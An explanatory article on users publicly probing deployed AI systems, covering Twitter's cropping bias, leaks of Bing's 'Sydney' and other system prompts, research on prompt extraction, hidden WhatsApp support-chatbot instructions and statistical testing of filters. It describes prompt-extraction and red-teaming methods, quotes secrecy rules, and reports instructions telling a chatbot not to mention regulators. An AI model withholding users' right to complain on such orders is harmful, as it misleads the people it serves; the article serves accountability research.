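# Public probing of deployed AI systems by their users as a check on AI companies

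## What public probing is and how it grew

In public probing, users test AI products on their own initiative and publish the results. For example, a user notices that a chatbot has started to avoid a subject, or that an image tool treats two faces differently, then tries a few variations and posts what came back. The post usually claims that the company has given the system some instruction, or that the system blocks something, has changed or has safeguards that fail.

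Public probing overlaps with red teaming, a term from military war games for testing a plan or system by trying to make it fail. AI companies run their own red teams and hire outside ones. Public probers have no contract or inside access, and they choose what to test. They work on the deployed system that the public uses, which includes the model and its surrounding instructions, filters, routing and app, so a company can change how the system behaves without changing the model.

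### One request, layer by layer

When someone asks a chatbot for a comic poem about a serving president, the app sends the message to the operator, the company that runs the product (it may have licensed the model from another firm). The app usually includes the earlier conversation and sometimes stored details about the user. The operator places a system prompt before the user's words. This is text, usually hidden from the user, that steers the model's tone, topics and limits. A routing step may then pick one of several models, for instance a fast, cheap one for easy requests and a slower one for hard or sensitive ones. The chosen model either writes the poem or declines to, which is called a refusal. Filters, which are separate programs and often trained classifiers, may check the request before it reaches the model, the answer afterwards, or both. The app then displays the result. Products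 differ in the details, and some have no routing.

Suppose the user gets a one-line apology instead of a poem. The cause could be a sentence in the system prompt, a tendency to refuse that the model learned in training, a switch to a more cautious model, or a filter that blocked a poem the model had already written. These can look identical on the screen.

| Layer | What the operator can change unannounced | What an outsider can observe |
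|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The wording, by editing text and with no retraining; different wording for different groups of users | Shifts in tone or subject; sometimes text that the model repeats, which may be genuine, partial or invented |
| Routing | Which model answers, and under what conditions | A model label, where the app displays one; jumps in speed, length or style |
| Model | A new version under the old product name | Answers and refusals, which vary from try to try |
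| Filter | The blocked subjects, and how sensitive the filter is | Stock wording, an error notice, an answer that vanishes halfway |
| App | How much history, stored detail or search material goes in with the message; what the screen shows | Visible features; differences from the same model reached through a developer interface |

Outsiders can observe little of an AI system beyond its outputs. Because models generate text partly at random, even an unchanged system gives different answers to the same question, so a single screenshot is weak evidence.

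Professional testers do not always cover these layers either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the larger systems around them and how users, models and their surroundings interact. It is a position paper and does not measure how often this gap matters. If its criticism is right, ordinary users are often among the first people to test the whole system under real conditions.

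### An informal kind of accountability

Whether public probing works as a check on AI companies depends on what counts as a check. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation and defence of what it has done. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor.

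Bovens had public bodies in mind, especially those of the European Union, but the parts of his account apply fairly well to companies too. A forum can be a parliament, a court or a single journalist. The obligation may be informal, like an official's obligation to appear at a press conference. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity. Bovens insists that some consequence be possible, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. Openness alone is similarly insufficient, because a forum still has to examine the documents that are published.

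Public probing of AI products typically begins when a user notices something odd and posts about it, generally with a screenshot. Other users try the same thing and report whether they get the same result. If enough of them do, reporters ask the company, which may confirm the behavior, deny it, fix it or not respond. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar sequence based on case studies: an audit begins, word spreads, users form and test hypotheses, and in the best case some remedy follows, though many audits stop partway.

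Public probing meets the obligation part of the definition least well, because the forum is a shifting crowd plus any reporters who take an interest, and it generally cannot compel a reply. Bovens classes such arrangements as "social accountability" and is doubtful about them. Whether they amount to full accountability remains an empirical question, because the power to judge and to sanction is often missing. Outsiders also struggle to work out who inside an organisation did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. AI products make this harder when one firm trains the model and another writes the system prompt.

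### Twitter's cropped photographs

The best-documented early case involved the saliency algorithm that Twitter used from 2018 to crop pictures in its timeline. The algorithm was a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look first. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a wide screenshot of himself and a Black colleague to show that Zoom had failed to recognise the colleague's face. Twitter's preview cropped out the colleague and showed only Madland, who is white.

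Madland flipped the picture left to right and got the same crop. According to Shen and colleagues, other users then continued the testing. In one widely shared thread, a user put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. To check whether McConnell's red tie was the cause, users swapped the two men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Users also varied backgrounds, contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. Few of them knew much about algorithms, but the better tests changed one thing at a time.

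Twitter replied within two weeks in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), which said its analyses had so far shown no racial or gender bias. Staff had put two faces from different groups into one image in random order, recorded which face held the most salient point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. The company conceded it should have published the method when it launched the feature.

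A larger analysis, published eight months after Madland's post, reached a different result. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% departure in favour of women over men. The gap in favour of white faces was 7% among women and 2% among men. The full study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* by Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), cites users' complaints as its motivation.

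The original test may have missed this partly because its sample was too small. In 200 trials, chance alone can move an even split by about seven percentage points in either direction, so if 4% means 54 picks in 100, a test of that size would usually fail to detect it. A handful of swapped photographs from users is far too few to measure such a small difference, and the McConnell pictures mainly showed how the system treated one pair of faces.

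The users also had a mixed record. They were right about race. On gender, they had posted crops that kept men and dropped women, but the larger test found that the crops tended to favour women. They had also posted crops centred on women's chests. When the company examined 100 images per group, about three in each 100 crops missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports jersey. The gender examples users posted were real, but they did not represent the general pattern.

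Twitter still stopped cropping standard photographs on its phone apps and concluded that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop. To find more problems, it shared the model and its cropping code and, between 30 July and 6 August 2021, ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty (Twitter, 2021). This was a one-off contest modelled on the bug bounties that pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) describes about four weeks of preparation, prizes from $500 to $3,500, and some thirty entries, most of which arrived in the last hours. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the algorithm favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Other winners found that it seldom picked out people in wheelchairs and that it favoured English text over Arabic script in memes.

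Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team behind the contest, told Tech Brew that companies had been getting "free labor" from users who did this work unasked. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, welcomed the contest but objected to a scoring rule that gave more points for harms that affected more people, which steered researchers away from harms to small groups such as trans people. The contest also took place only because executives agreed to it. In Bovens's terms, Twitter chose to appear before the forum and also set its rules.

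### Bing Chat and "Sydney"

Chatbots gave probers a new target, the system prompt. Microsoft announced its AI-powered Bing search on 7 February 2023. Two days later a student, Kevin Liu, posted what looked like the chatbot's hidden instructions, in which it went by the codename Sydney. Simon Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted some of the rules. Sydney had to keep its codename secret and treat its rules as "confidential and permanent." It also could not write jokes, poems or stories for influential politicians, activists or heads of state. A user whose request was refused under that last rule would have had no way of knowing that an instruction from Microsoft was the cause.

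Language models can invent plausible text, and The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the whole document might be hallucinated or out of date. Liu acknowledged that a date in it looked odd, but added that the chatbot kept producing similar text. WinBuzzer (2023) reported that another student, Marvin von Hagen, then obtained the instructions by a different method. By Friday, 10 February, Microsoft seemed to have stopped the leak. On 14 February, Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications at Microsoft, confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine, according to an Ars Technica report archived in the AI Incident Database.

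That took five days, whereas Twitter's fuller answer took eight months. Microsoft was faster partly because it could check a claim about its own text by opening a file, while Twitter had to run an experiment to learn how its model treated faces in general. Press interest also helped. The timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a news story on the leak by 10 February and a New York Times piece on the chatbot's unsettling behaviour by 16 February. The episode did little to hold Microsoft accountable. The company confirmed a fact, and its most visible immediate response was to stop people from reading the rules.

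Such secrecy did not last long. In May 2023 von Hagen recovered the instructions of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, which included a rule against revealing the rules. In *GitHub Copilot Chat leaked prompt* (2023), Willison advised companies to stop trying to prevent such leaks, because the attempt only adds to the embarrassment when the text comes out.

### Who does this, and why

A small community of probers already existed when Sydney appeared. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of its members in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They approached the people most active in online discussions and asked each for further names. The interviewees included a penetration tester, a game designer, several academics and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. One estimated that the whole scene was "at most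 like a dozen people on Twitter." Others pointed to Reddit, Discord, TikTok and an invitation-only Slack group for professional red teamers.

Most interviewees took part for fun, in their own time. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. Many were also worried about misinformation, automated hacking, or companies' confidence that they had their models under control. Some wanted a job in the field or an audience. None expressed a wish to do harm, but people would be unlikely to tell an interviewer if they had one, as Inie and colleagues acknowledge. Good faith in the legal sense depends on conduct as well as motive. The sample is heavily male, and of the twelve non-male practitioners the researchers approached, four agreed to talk. The method shows the range of motives but provides little evidence of how common each one is.

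The most useful result for judging a finding is that most interviewees had no orderly way of storing their inputs or the model's outputs, though many said they should have one. People shared what they learned as screenshots. Companies kept updating the models, so an input that worked one day might fail the next, and a prober without notes could not tell whether the system had changed or the first result had been a fluke. Probing for fun probably skews the record too, since people post startling answers and seldom the dull ones that came before them.

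Many more people now take part. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others at a single event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and that public platforms such as RedTeam Arena now collect large numbers of attempted attacks. Events like these are borderline cases of public probing because an organiser chooses the target and the task.

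### What users find, and what they miss

Shen and colleagues define everyday algorithm auditing as the ways ordinary users detect, understand and question harmful machine behaviour during normal use. They gathered 15 cases, from search engines to a credit card, and studied four closely. They argue that users can catch problems that expert audits miss because the auditors lack relevant life experience or because nobody foresaw how people would use the product. They cite a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system and learned only after launch that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches."

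The fifteen cases cannot show how often users succeed. The researchers started from well-known episodes and found the rest through news and social media, so complaints that drew little attention were unlikely to be included. The set does contain one such complaint. In January 2019, well before Madland's post, a user pointed out that Twitter's preview of a news picture had cut off the heads of two women and kept those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in, and nothing came of it.

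Their other close comparison is more troubling, because the complaint with better evidence got less publicity. From 2011, small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that declined to buy advertising. They compared notes on Yelp's own forums, and the dispute drew wide publicity and led to almost 700 lawsuits over the years, which failed for lack of scientific evidence. Guests on Booking.com established that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10, and a researcher later confirmed this with a formal audit. That finding got little publicity, though the site eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Shen and colleagues suggest that the Yelp dispute drew more attention because livelihoods were at stake and because Booking.com gave its reviewers no place to talk to one another.

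In a recent experiment, Park and colleagues asked 71 people to attack a shopping chatbot built for the study on Google's Gemini 2.5, both with and without AI assistants that proposed attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. Participants succeeded in an average of 4.0% of attacks without the assistants and 14.2% with them. Producing a failure on demand is different from noticing one among millions of ordinary conversations, but the low unaided rate suggests that a few failed attempts by amateurs are poor evidence that a system is sound. A drawback of the assistants was that participants often accepted their verdicts and draft reports with little change.

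Testers' backgrounds seem to matter as much as their skill, although there is little direct evidence for this. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research suggesting that testers' perspectives shape which risks they uncover. It presents a tool that lets a tester write a persona, such as a yoga instructor or a political strategist, and has an AI rework test inputs in that character. Eleven industry practitioners tried the tool, and it led them towards attacks they would not have thought of themselves. They were also more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote the persona in the first person. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that automated personas only approximate real human perspectives.

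Park and colleagues also showed the resulting audit records to four practitioners whose job is to act on such reports. Besides a summary of failures, the practitioners wanted information that a typical social media screenshot lacks: how much the testers had covered, including the attacks that failed, how each finding came about, and how to rerun a successful attack after a fix.

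## Checking whether a leaked system prompt is genuine

Microsoft confirmed that the leaked Sydney prompt was genuine, but companies neither confirm nor deny most leaks. Typically, someone posts a long block of text and reports that a chatbot produced it, and readers have to decide whether the operator wrote it or the chatbot made it up.

A leaked system prompt can be "genuine" in several senses, and evidence for one may not support the others. The company may have written the text but never used it, or used it last month and since replaced it. A copy may be right in substance but wrong in wording, which matters when the dispute is about one word, such as "never". An instruction may also be real, current and accurately copied, but the model may not follow it.

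### Recital, paraphrase and invention

A language model receives any system prompt and the conversation as one continuous text. When a user asks for its instructions, the model answers by continuing that text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the text includes a system prompt, the model can copy it. Models are good at copying text from the current conversation, so the copy can be exact.

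Models often paraphrase their system prompts instead of quoting them. In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues collected and graded such answers from 41 commercial models for their paper *Just Ask*. Only one model, xAI's Grok, gave actual prompt text with its formatting marks. About 29% gave a detailed reconstruction with specific rules, and 68% gave little more than a name and some general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm. Zheng and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to describe their behaviour rather than quote their instructions. Even if such a description is accurate, nobody can hold the company to its wording.

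Models invent instructions because they can produce a plausible answer to a request for them even when none exist. Training text contains published prompts, leaked prompts and much writing about both, so an invented prompt tends to look right. It can still get basic facts wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and five of those named OpenAI. Six of the eleven never gave the right answer, even when the researchers repeated and reworded the question. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training text that includes the output of better-known models.

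A model can also recite a real text that it learned in training but that was never in its system prompt. This happened with Claude, as described below.

A leaked prompt is also hard to assess if the tester doesn't report whether it came from the maker's own app or from a service for developers. Zheng and colleagues used OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Developers who use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had little or no hidden text to recover, and would be expected to give a bland self-description. The same model may have a long prompt in its maker's app.

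### Ranking the evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One screenshot | A screen showed this text once, if nobody edited the image | Whether the model invented the text, or an earlier message asked for it |
| Repeated recovery by independent people | The text is not a one-off accident or one person's forgery | Whether the model repeats the same invention each time |
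| Match with behaviour | The product acts as the instruction would make it act | Whether training, a filter or some other instruction is the cause |
| Match with text the company has published | The wording is the company's | Whether the finder or the model copied the public version; whether the product uses a different one |
| Match with program code or archived pages | The wording existed in that place on that date | Whether the product used it, and whether it changed any answers |
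| Confirmation by the company | The company accepts the text as its own | Exact wording and current use, unless the company addresses them |

The top three rows depend at least partly on the model's output. The others are stronger evidence because they use a record that exists independently of the model.

A chatbot's behaviour is useful evidence of whether a leaked prompt is genuine only when the instruction being tested is unusual. Testers learn nothing from seeing a chatbot follow a rule to be polite, since nearly every chatbot is polite, but they can check whether it refuses to joke about heads of state, as the Sydney prompt required. The best comparison is with the same model accessed through a developer interface, without the operator's prompt. If the unusual behaviour appears only in the app, the operator has probably added something, although it could be a filter rather than a prompt.

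Some companies now publish their system prompts, so a tester can try a recovery method on a published prompt before trusting it on a secret one. A match shows that the method can work, but not that it worked on the disputed prompt.

The order of the last two rows is debatable. A company can check the file itself, which no outsider can do, but it has an interest in the answer and can keep its confirmation vague. An archived page is free of that conflict of interest and preserves the exact words, but it doesn't show what they were for. The best-supported cases have both a company's confirmation and an archived page.

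### What a passed check is worth

The choice of check strongly affects how confident a tester can be that a leaked prompt is genuine. Suppose a tester has 200 leaked prompts, 100 genuine and 100 invented, and checks each one by asking the model again to see whether the same content comes back. If 95 of the genuine prompts and 40 of the invented ones pass, then 95 of the 135 that pass are genuine, so a prompt that passes has about a 70% chance of being real.

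Suppose the tester instead compares all 200 prompts with an independent document, such as program code, and 95 of the genuine prompts match but only 5 of the invented ones do. Then 95% of the 100 prompts that pass are genuine. Genuine prompts pass both checks equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often invented prompts pass, which someone posting a leak can seldom know.

The general rule is a multiplication:

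odds after the check = odds before × (share of genuine prompts that pass ÷ share of invented prompts that pass)

The ratio in brackets is about 2.4 for the consistency check and 19 for the document check. If the checks are independent, a prompt that passes both has odds of about 45 to 1 of being genuine, or a probability of about 98%.

Running the consistency check three times provides little more evidence than running it once. If an invented prompt passed the first time because the model has a stock answer, it will pass the second and third times for the same reason. The probability that the prompt is genuine therefore stays close to 70%, and treating the three passes as independent would wrongly raise it to 93%.

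The starting odds matter as well. If only one in ten such posts is genuine, passing the consistency check raises the probability from 10% to 21%, and passing the document check raises it to 68%.

Checking for consistency is much better at exposing invented prompts than at confirming real ones. If a prompt is equally likely to be genuine or invented before the check, one that fails has only about an 8% chance of being genuine (5 of the 65 that fail). Failure is somewhat weaker evidence with real products, because a genuine prompt can also fail if the company edits it between two attempts or gives different users different versions.

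### When agreement means little

The example's 40% pass rate for invented prompts may be too low. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of web text, some of which comes from other chatbots. Almost any model asked for its rules will list helpfulness, honesty and a refusal to assist with crime, so answers will agree on these points across runs of one model and even across models from rival companies. If 80% of invented prompts passed the consistency check, a pass would raise the probability that a prompt is genuine only from 50% to 54%.

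*Just Ask* relied on a check of this kind. Zheng and colleagues used a separate model to convert each recovered text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when both point the same way. Their consistency score averages the similarity between repeats of one method and the similarity between different methods. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a success.

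All 41 models passed, including the eleven that named the wrong developer, so the test can do little to separate real prompts from invented ones. With a threshold of 0.8, 73% would have passed, and with 0.85, only 46%.

The problem is clearer in an example from the paper's appendix, which compares two short self-descriptions, each with a company name, a claim to be helpful and honest, and a refusal of illegal requests. They score 0.891, which the paper treats as a successful recovery with high confidence. The text the researchers recovered from Grok scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published, so two pieces of boilerplate can score as high on this measure as a good copy compared with its original.

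Zheng and colleagues concede that, where no public text exists, their score measures agreement and not accuracy. They also report that consistency closely tracked accuracy in conversations where they knew the true prompt. This supports the method, but those systems all had a prompt to recover, so the result gives no estimate of how often an invented prompt would pass, which is the most important number for the calculation.

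The same doubt applies to one of the paper's broader findings. Of the prompts it analysed, 96% referred to avoiding harm and 91% to being helpful. Zheng and colleagues read this as a sign that the industry has converged on the same principles. They may be right, but models that had learned a common way of describing themselves would produce the same percentages even if none of the text came from a real prompt.

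### The Claude Code comparison

*Just Ask* has better evidence for one product, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. Users install the program on their own computers, so the software package contains its prompts, and a group called Piebald AI had extracted and published them. Claude Code hands parts of its work to helper agents that have their own prompts, including one called Explore that looks through files. Zheng and colleagues recovered Explore's prompt through conversation, compared it with the text in the package, and got a similarity of 0.94. The wording differed in places, but both versions contained the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files.

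This comparison is much stronger evidence than agreement between runs, because the package text never passed through the model's answers. However, the 0.94 applies only to Explore, the shortest of the five prompts recovered from Claude Code, at 439 tokens out of 6,973. The paper also describes a close match for a second helper, Plan, with the same four-step process and the same limits on tools.

Other comparisons with known text gave lower scores. Besides the 0.89 for Grok, the method scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants whose source code is public. When the researchers gave their own prompts to four leading models, without telling the models to keep them secret, the average was 0.72. The 0.94 is therefore the top of a wide range, and recovered prompts are usually less accurate than that.

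The similarity score can also miss small differences that matter. An embedding captures a text's topic and rough meaning, so two prompts that differ by a "not", a number or an exception can get nearly the same score. Dropping one sentence from a long prompt hardly changes the score either, even though a public dispute may be entirely about that sentence. A high score supports the claim that a company's instructions cover certain topics, but showing that the company wrote a particular sentence requires finding it in the package.

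Even then, the match applies only to one version of the software. A program can also choose parts of its prompt based on the user's settings, so a sentence in the package may never reach the model for some users.

### Collections of leaked prompts

Most people see leaked prompts in public collections on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and researchers have started to use these collections in their work. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed prompts from 88 commercial products and judged that 34 contained at least one instruction that worked against users' interests. This serious charge depends on the prompts being genuine.

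Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six collections and checked them in two ways. One was to ask the maintainers how they vetted submissions. The maintainers reported recovering each prompt in several separate chats and judging whether it was coherent and plausible for the product. Repeated recovery is the consistency check, with the weaknesses already described, although it is stronger when the recovered text is long and specific.

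The researchers also looked for the same product in the other five collections and measured the overlap between the two texts:

overlap = 2 × matching characters ÷ (length of one text + length of the other)

Fifty of the 88 prompts had a counterpart in another collection. Of those, 22 overlapped by more than 70%, 12 by more than 90%, and 8 were practically identical. The other 38 appeared in only one collection, so readers have only the maintainers' word that they are genuine.

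A low overlap does not prove forgery. One collection's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 102,000 characters long and another's was 237,000, because the longer one included technical descriptions of the model's tools. Even if the longer text contained all of the shorter one, the formula would give an overlap of at most about 60%. Two copies of a GPT-5 prompt overlapped by only 26.1%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to differences in dates and tools.

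High overlap between collections of leaked prompts is weak evidence that nobody fabricated the text. Different people maintain the collections, but they can copy from each other or from the same social media post, and copying is the simplest explanation when two files match exactly. A record of each recovery, with its date, the type of account and the full conversation, would help readers distinguish two separate discoveries from one discovery posted twice, but few leaks come with one.

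Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the prompts match what the companies were running, and that leaked collections probably overrepresent products whose prompts are easy to recover. Their findings on the 34 products are therefore good leads, but a writer would need to check the particular sentence in a product's leaked prompt before naming that product in a complaint or a news story.

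### The GPT-5 prompt on Reddit

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, a Reddit user posted what was supposed to be its exact system prompt. Çıtak (2025), in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, reported that the text had appeared on GitHub a day earlier. The Reddit user could have seen the GitHub post, so the two appearances don't necessarily corroborate each other.

The text began with the model's name and listed the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024. It included instructions to avoid phrases such as "want me to do that" and to ask at most one clarifying question, at the start of an answer. Users of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, doubted that others could reproduce the text, and some suggested it might be a decoy. OpenAI had neither published nor confirmed it when Çıtak wrote, on 12 August.

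Çıtak also objected that OpenAI's launch material described a system that routes requests between models, which seems at odds with a single fixed prompt. But an operator can place the same prompt before every model it routes to, or give each model its own. Routing does make the phrase "the GPT-5 system prompt" questionable, since a genuine text might be one of several.

Checking whether ChatGPT uses the banned phrases would not settle much about whether the leaked prompt is genuine. If ChatGPT still ended its answers with offers of more help, the prompt could be real, because operators write such rules for models that have the habit, and models do not always obey. If the offers were rare, training could be the reason. A tester would have to compare how often they appear in the app with how often they appear when the same model runs without the prompt, over many answers. A clearly lower rate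 in the app would support that one rule, but would not show that the rest of the text is genuine.

Given the evidence available that week, the text could fairly be described only as plausible and of unknown origin, because an invented prompt would also have had the right form.

### Claude's "soul document"

The text that Richard Weiss recovered from Claude 4.5 Opus in late 2025 also began as model output, and at first it looked less credible than the GPT-5 prompt. He was recovering the system prompt on the day of the model's release when a section called "soul_overview" appeared. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss was used to Claude models inventing sections at the start of their system prompts, and knew that people would suspect the same here. But the section was unusually specific, and when Weiss regenerated the answer ten times, the only difference was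 one missing parenthesis.

That is stronger evidence than the agreement in *Just Ask*, because the wording matched as well as the gist. An improvised passage usually changes from one try to the next because a model's answers are partly random. If an improvising model had a 99% chance of picking the same word at every step, it would repeat a 1,000-word passage exactly about once in 23,000 tries. However, Weiss regenerated one answer in one conversation, so all ten versions followed the same earlier text. A model will also faithfully repeat text it has made up if an operator or developer turns the randomness down.

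Stable wording suggested that the model either had the text in its context or had learned it thoroughly, but could not show which, or who had written the text. Weiss concluded that the document, about 14,000 tokens long, had shaped the model's character during training and was not part of the system prompt. A careful tester who checked it against the system prompt that Anthropic publishes would therefore not have found it there, and might have dismissed a real document as an invention.

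Willison had seen the text but waited for confirmation before writing about it. On 2 December, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who had been working on the document, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples. Askell said the versions people had recovered were not always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Askell did not quantify how closely they matched, and added that Anthropic was still revising the document and intended to release it in full.

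The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* both reported the confirmation, but both relied on Askell's statement, so they count as a single source.

Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution, on 21 January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives its length as more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times that of the recovered text. Anthropic had kept working on the document in between, so the difference in length doesn't show that Weiss missed more than half of it. A fair test would need the version Anthropic used to train Claude 4.5 Opus. The public record supports the claims that the document was real, that Anthropic used it in training and that the recovered copies were mostly accurate, but it doesn't establish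 that any particular sentence in them is accurate.

Askell's reply is a good model for a company answering a leak. In only a few sentences, it covered whether the text was real, what Anthropic had used it for, and how far to trust the copies.

### WhatsApp's help pages

The text in the WhatsApp case came from web pages, so there was no need to check whether a model had made it up. On 8 October 2026 Redact, a company that sells software for deleting personal data, noticed passages in the code of WhatsApp's help pages that did not appear on screen. Its founder, Dan Saltman, reported on 19 October in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (2026) that Redact had then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre, saved a copy of each, and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

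One block was on the page about deleting an account. Users can do that only in the app on their main phone, so someone who has lost the phone or the number cannot. The visible note said that WhatsApp would eventually remove such users' accounts automatically. The hidden text repeated this and added: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also instructed the chatbot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account for the user.

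Another block, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. From then on the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up. Yet WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users that they have the right to complain to a data protection authority, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) pointed out. (This is a security news site, not the programmers' forum.)

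Most of the 102 blocks were routine. They clarified words that people confuse, sent questions to the right page or described paid plans, and one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Redact also checked 300 Facebook and Instagram help pages and found no such notes. A fair account would include both facts, because the phrase "102 hidden instructions" on its own makes all of them sound scandalous.

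Redact has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to delete data, but that matters little here because others could check the evidence without trusting Redact. The Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, has a copy of the account deletion page from 9 October with the hidden instructions and one from 18 October without them. Journalists at WIRED, a technology magazine, examined archived copies from 9 October and found the instructions, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Redact's log of its checks shows that the instructions disappeared from all 80 pages between the evening of 15 October and the early hours of 18 October, according to Rijo's *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (2026). Cornelißen writes that this followed WIRED's enquiry to the company behind the pages.

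WhatsApp then confirmed to WIRED that the notes were instructions for the chatbot that answers people who message WhatsApp Support. It said they had appeared in the pages because of a bug, which it had fixed. A spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, said the company wants its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". Cornelißen accepts that a support chatbot should not assess lawsuits but replies that mentioning that a regulator exists is not legal advice. That seems right, especially as WhatsApp's privacy policy also mentions the regulator. WhatsApp and Cornelißen disagree about whether the instruction was justified, but nobody disputes that it was real.

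This makes it the best authenticated of the three texts. But Redact read the instructions without testing the chatbot's answers, so nobody outside the company knows the most important fact, which is whether the chatbot ever steered a user away from a regulator. The archived copies also don't show how long the notes had been there before October, or who or what else had read them. According to Redact, WhatsApp's servers also sent the blocks to Google's and Bing's crawlers.

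The chatbot may still have the same instructions even though the notes are gone from the public pages. WhatsApp described the bug as the notes appearing on those pages, so fixing it only required removing them. A user could test this by asking WhatsApp Support, as someone locked out of an account, where to complain, and repeating the question often enough to rule out chance. An answer that named the Irish Data Protection Commission would suggest that WhatsApp had dropped the rule or that the chatbot did not follow it. Answers that left out regulators would be harder to interpret, since a chatbot with no such rule might also leave them out.

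## Working out what a filter blocks

Redact could read WhatsApp's rules because they were in the code of a public page. Users can't read most rules, so they have to infer them by comparing requests that go through with requests that fail.

A common mistake is to collect only the questions a chatbot declined. Someone who suspects that a chatbot avoids elections might post five election questions it declined. Without a comparison to questions on other topics, readers can't tell whether the chatbot was avoiding elections or would have declined questions about almost anything that day.

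### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two requests that differ in one feature. To test whether an app blocks the word "election", a tester could ask for a notice reminding parents that the school council election is on Friday, then for the same notice about the school council picnic. Nobody has a good reason to block either. If the app blocks the election version far more often across many pairs, then the word, or something that comes with it, makes the difference. Twitter users did this when they swapped McConnell's and Obama's ties.

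Harmless requests are safer to test with and more informative. If a request is close to something dangerous, blocking it may be correct, so the tester learns little about whether the rule is too broad.

Testers need to start a new conversation for each request, because apps send earlier messages along with later ones. In some products, a block can also affect later requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for developers, describes an optional feature that passes a blocked request to another Claude model. Later requests in the same conversation can then go straight to the second model for about an hour. A tester who ran every pair in one conversation could trigger the filter once and then record an hour of answers from the wrong model.

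The tester should also randomise the order and run the two halves of a pair close together, so as not to mistake a product update for an effect of the word. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as a block, including whether a vague, watered-down answer does. People who decide this after reading the answers tend to favour their own theory.

### Forty pairs

Suppose a tester runs 40 pairs. In 14 of them the app blocks only the version with the term, and in 2 it blocks only the version without it. In the other 24 it blocks both versions or allows both.

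Those 24 pairs give no hint about which version the app is more likely to block, so McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, leaves them out. If the term made no difference, each of the remaining 16 pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. There are 65,536 possible sequences of 16 tosses. One of them has no tails, 16 have one tail and 120 have two, and the same counts apply to heads. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2 is therefore:

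p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.004

That is about one in 240, so the term very probably matters. The p-value doesn't measure how much it matters, but the tester can estimate that by comparing block rates. Out of 40 pairs, the app blocked the version with the term 12 more times than the version without it, a gap of 30 percentage points. A good report gives both the p-value and the gap. It also says how many of the 24 pairs with matching results were blocked, because if nearly all of them were, something besides the term is triggering many of the blocks.

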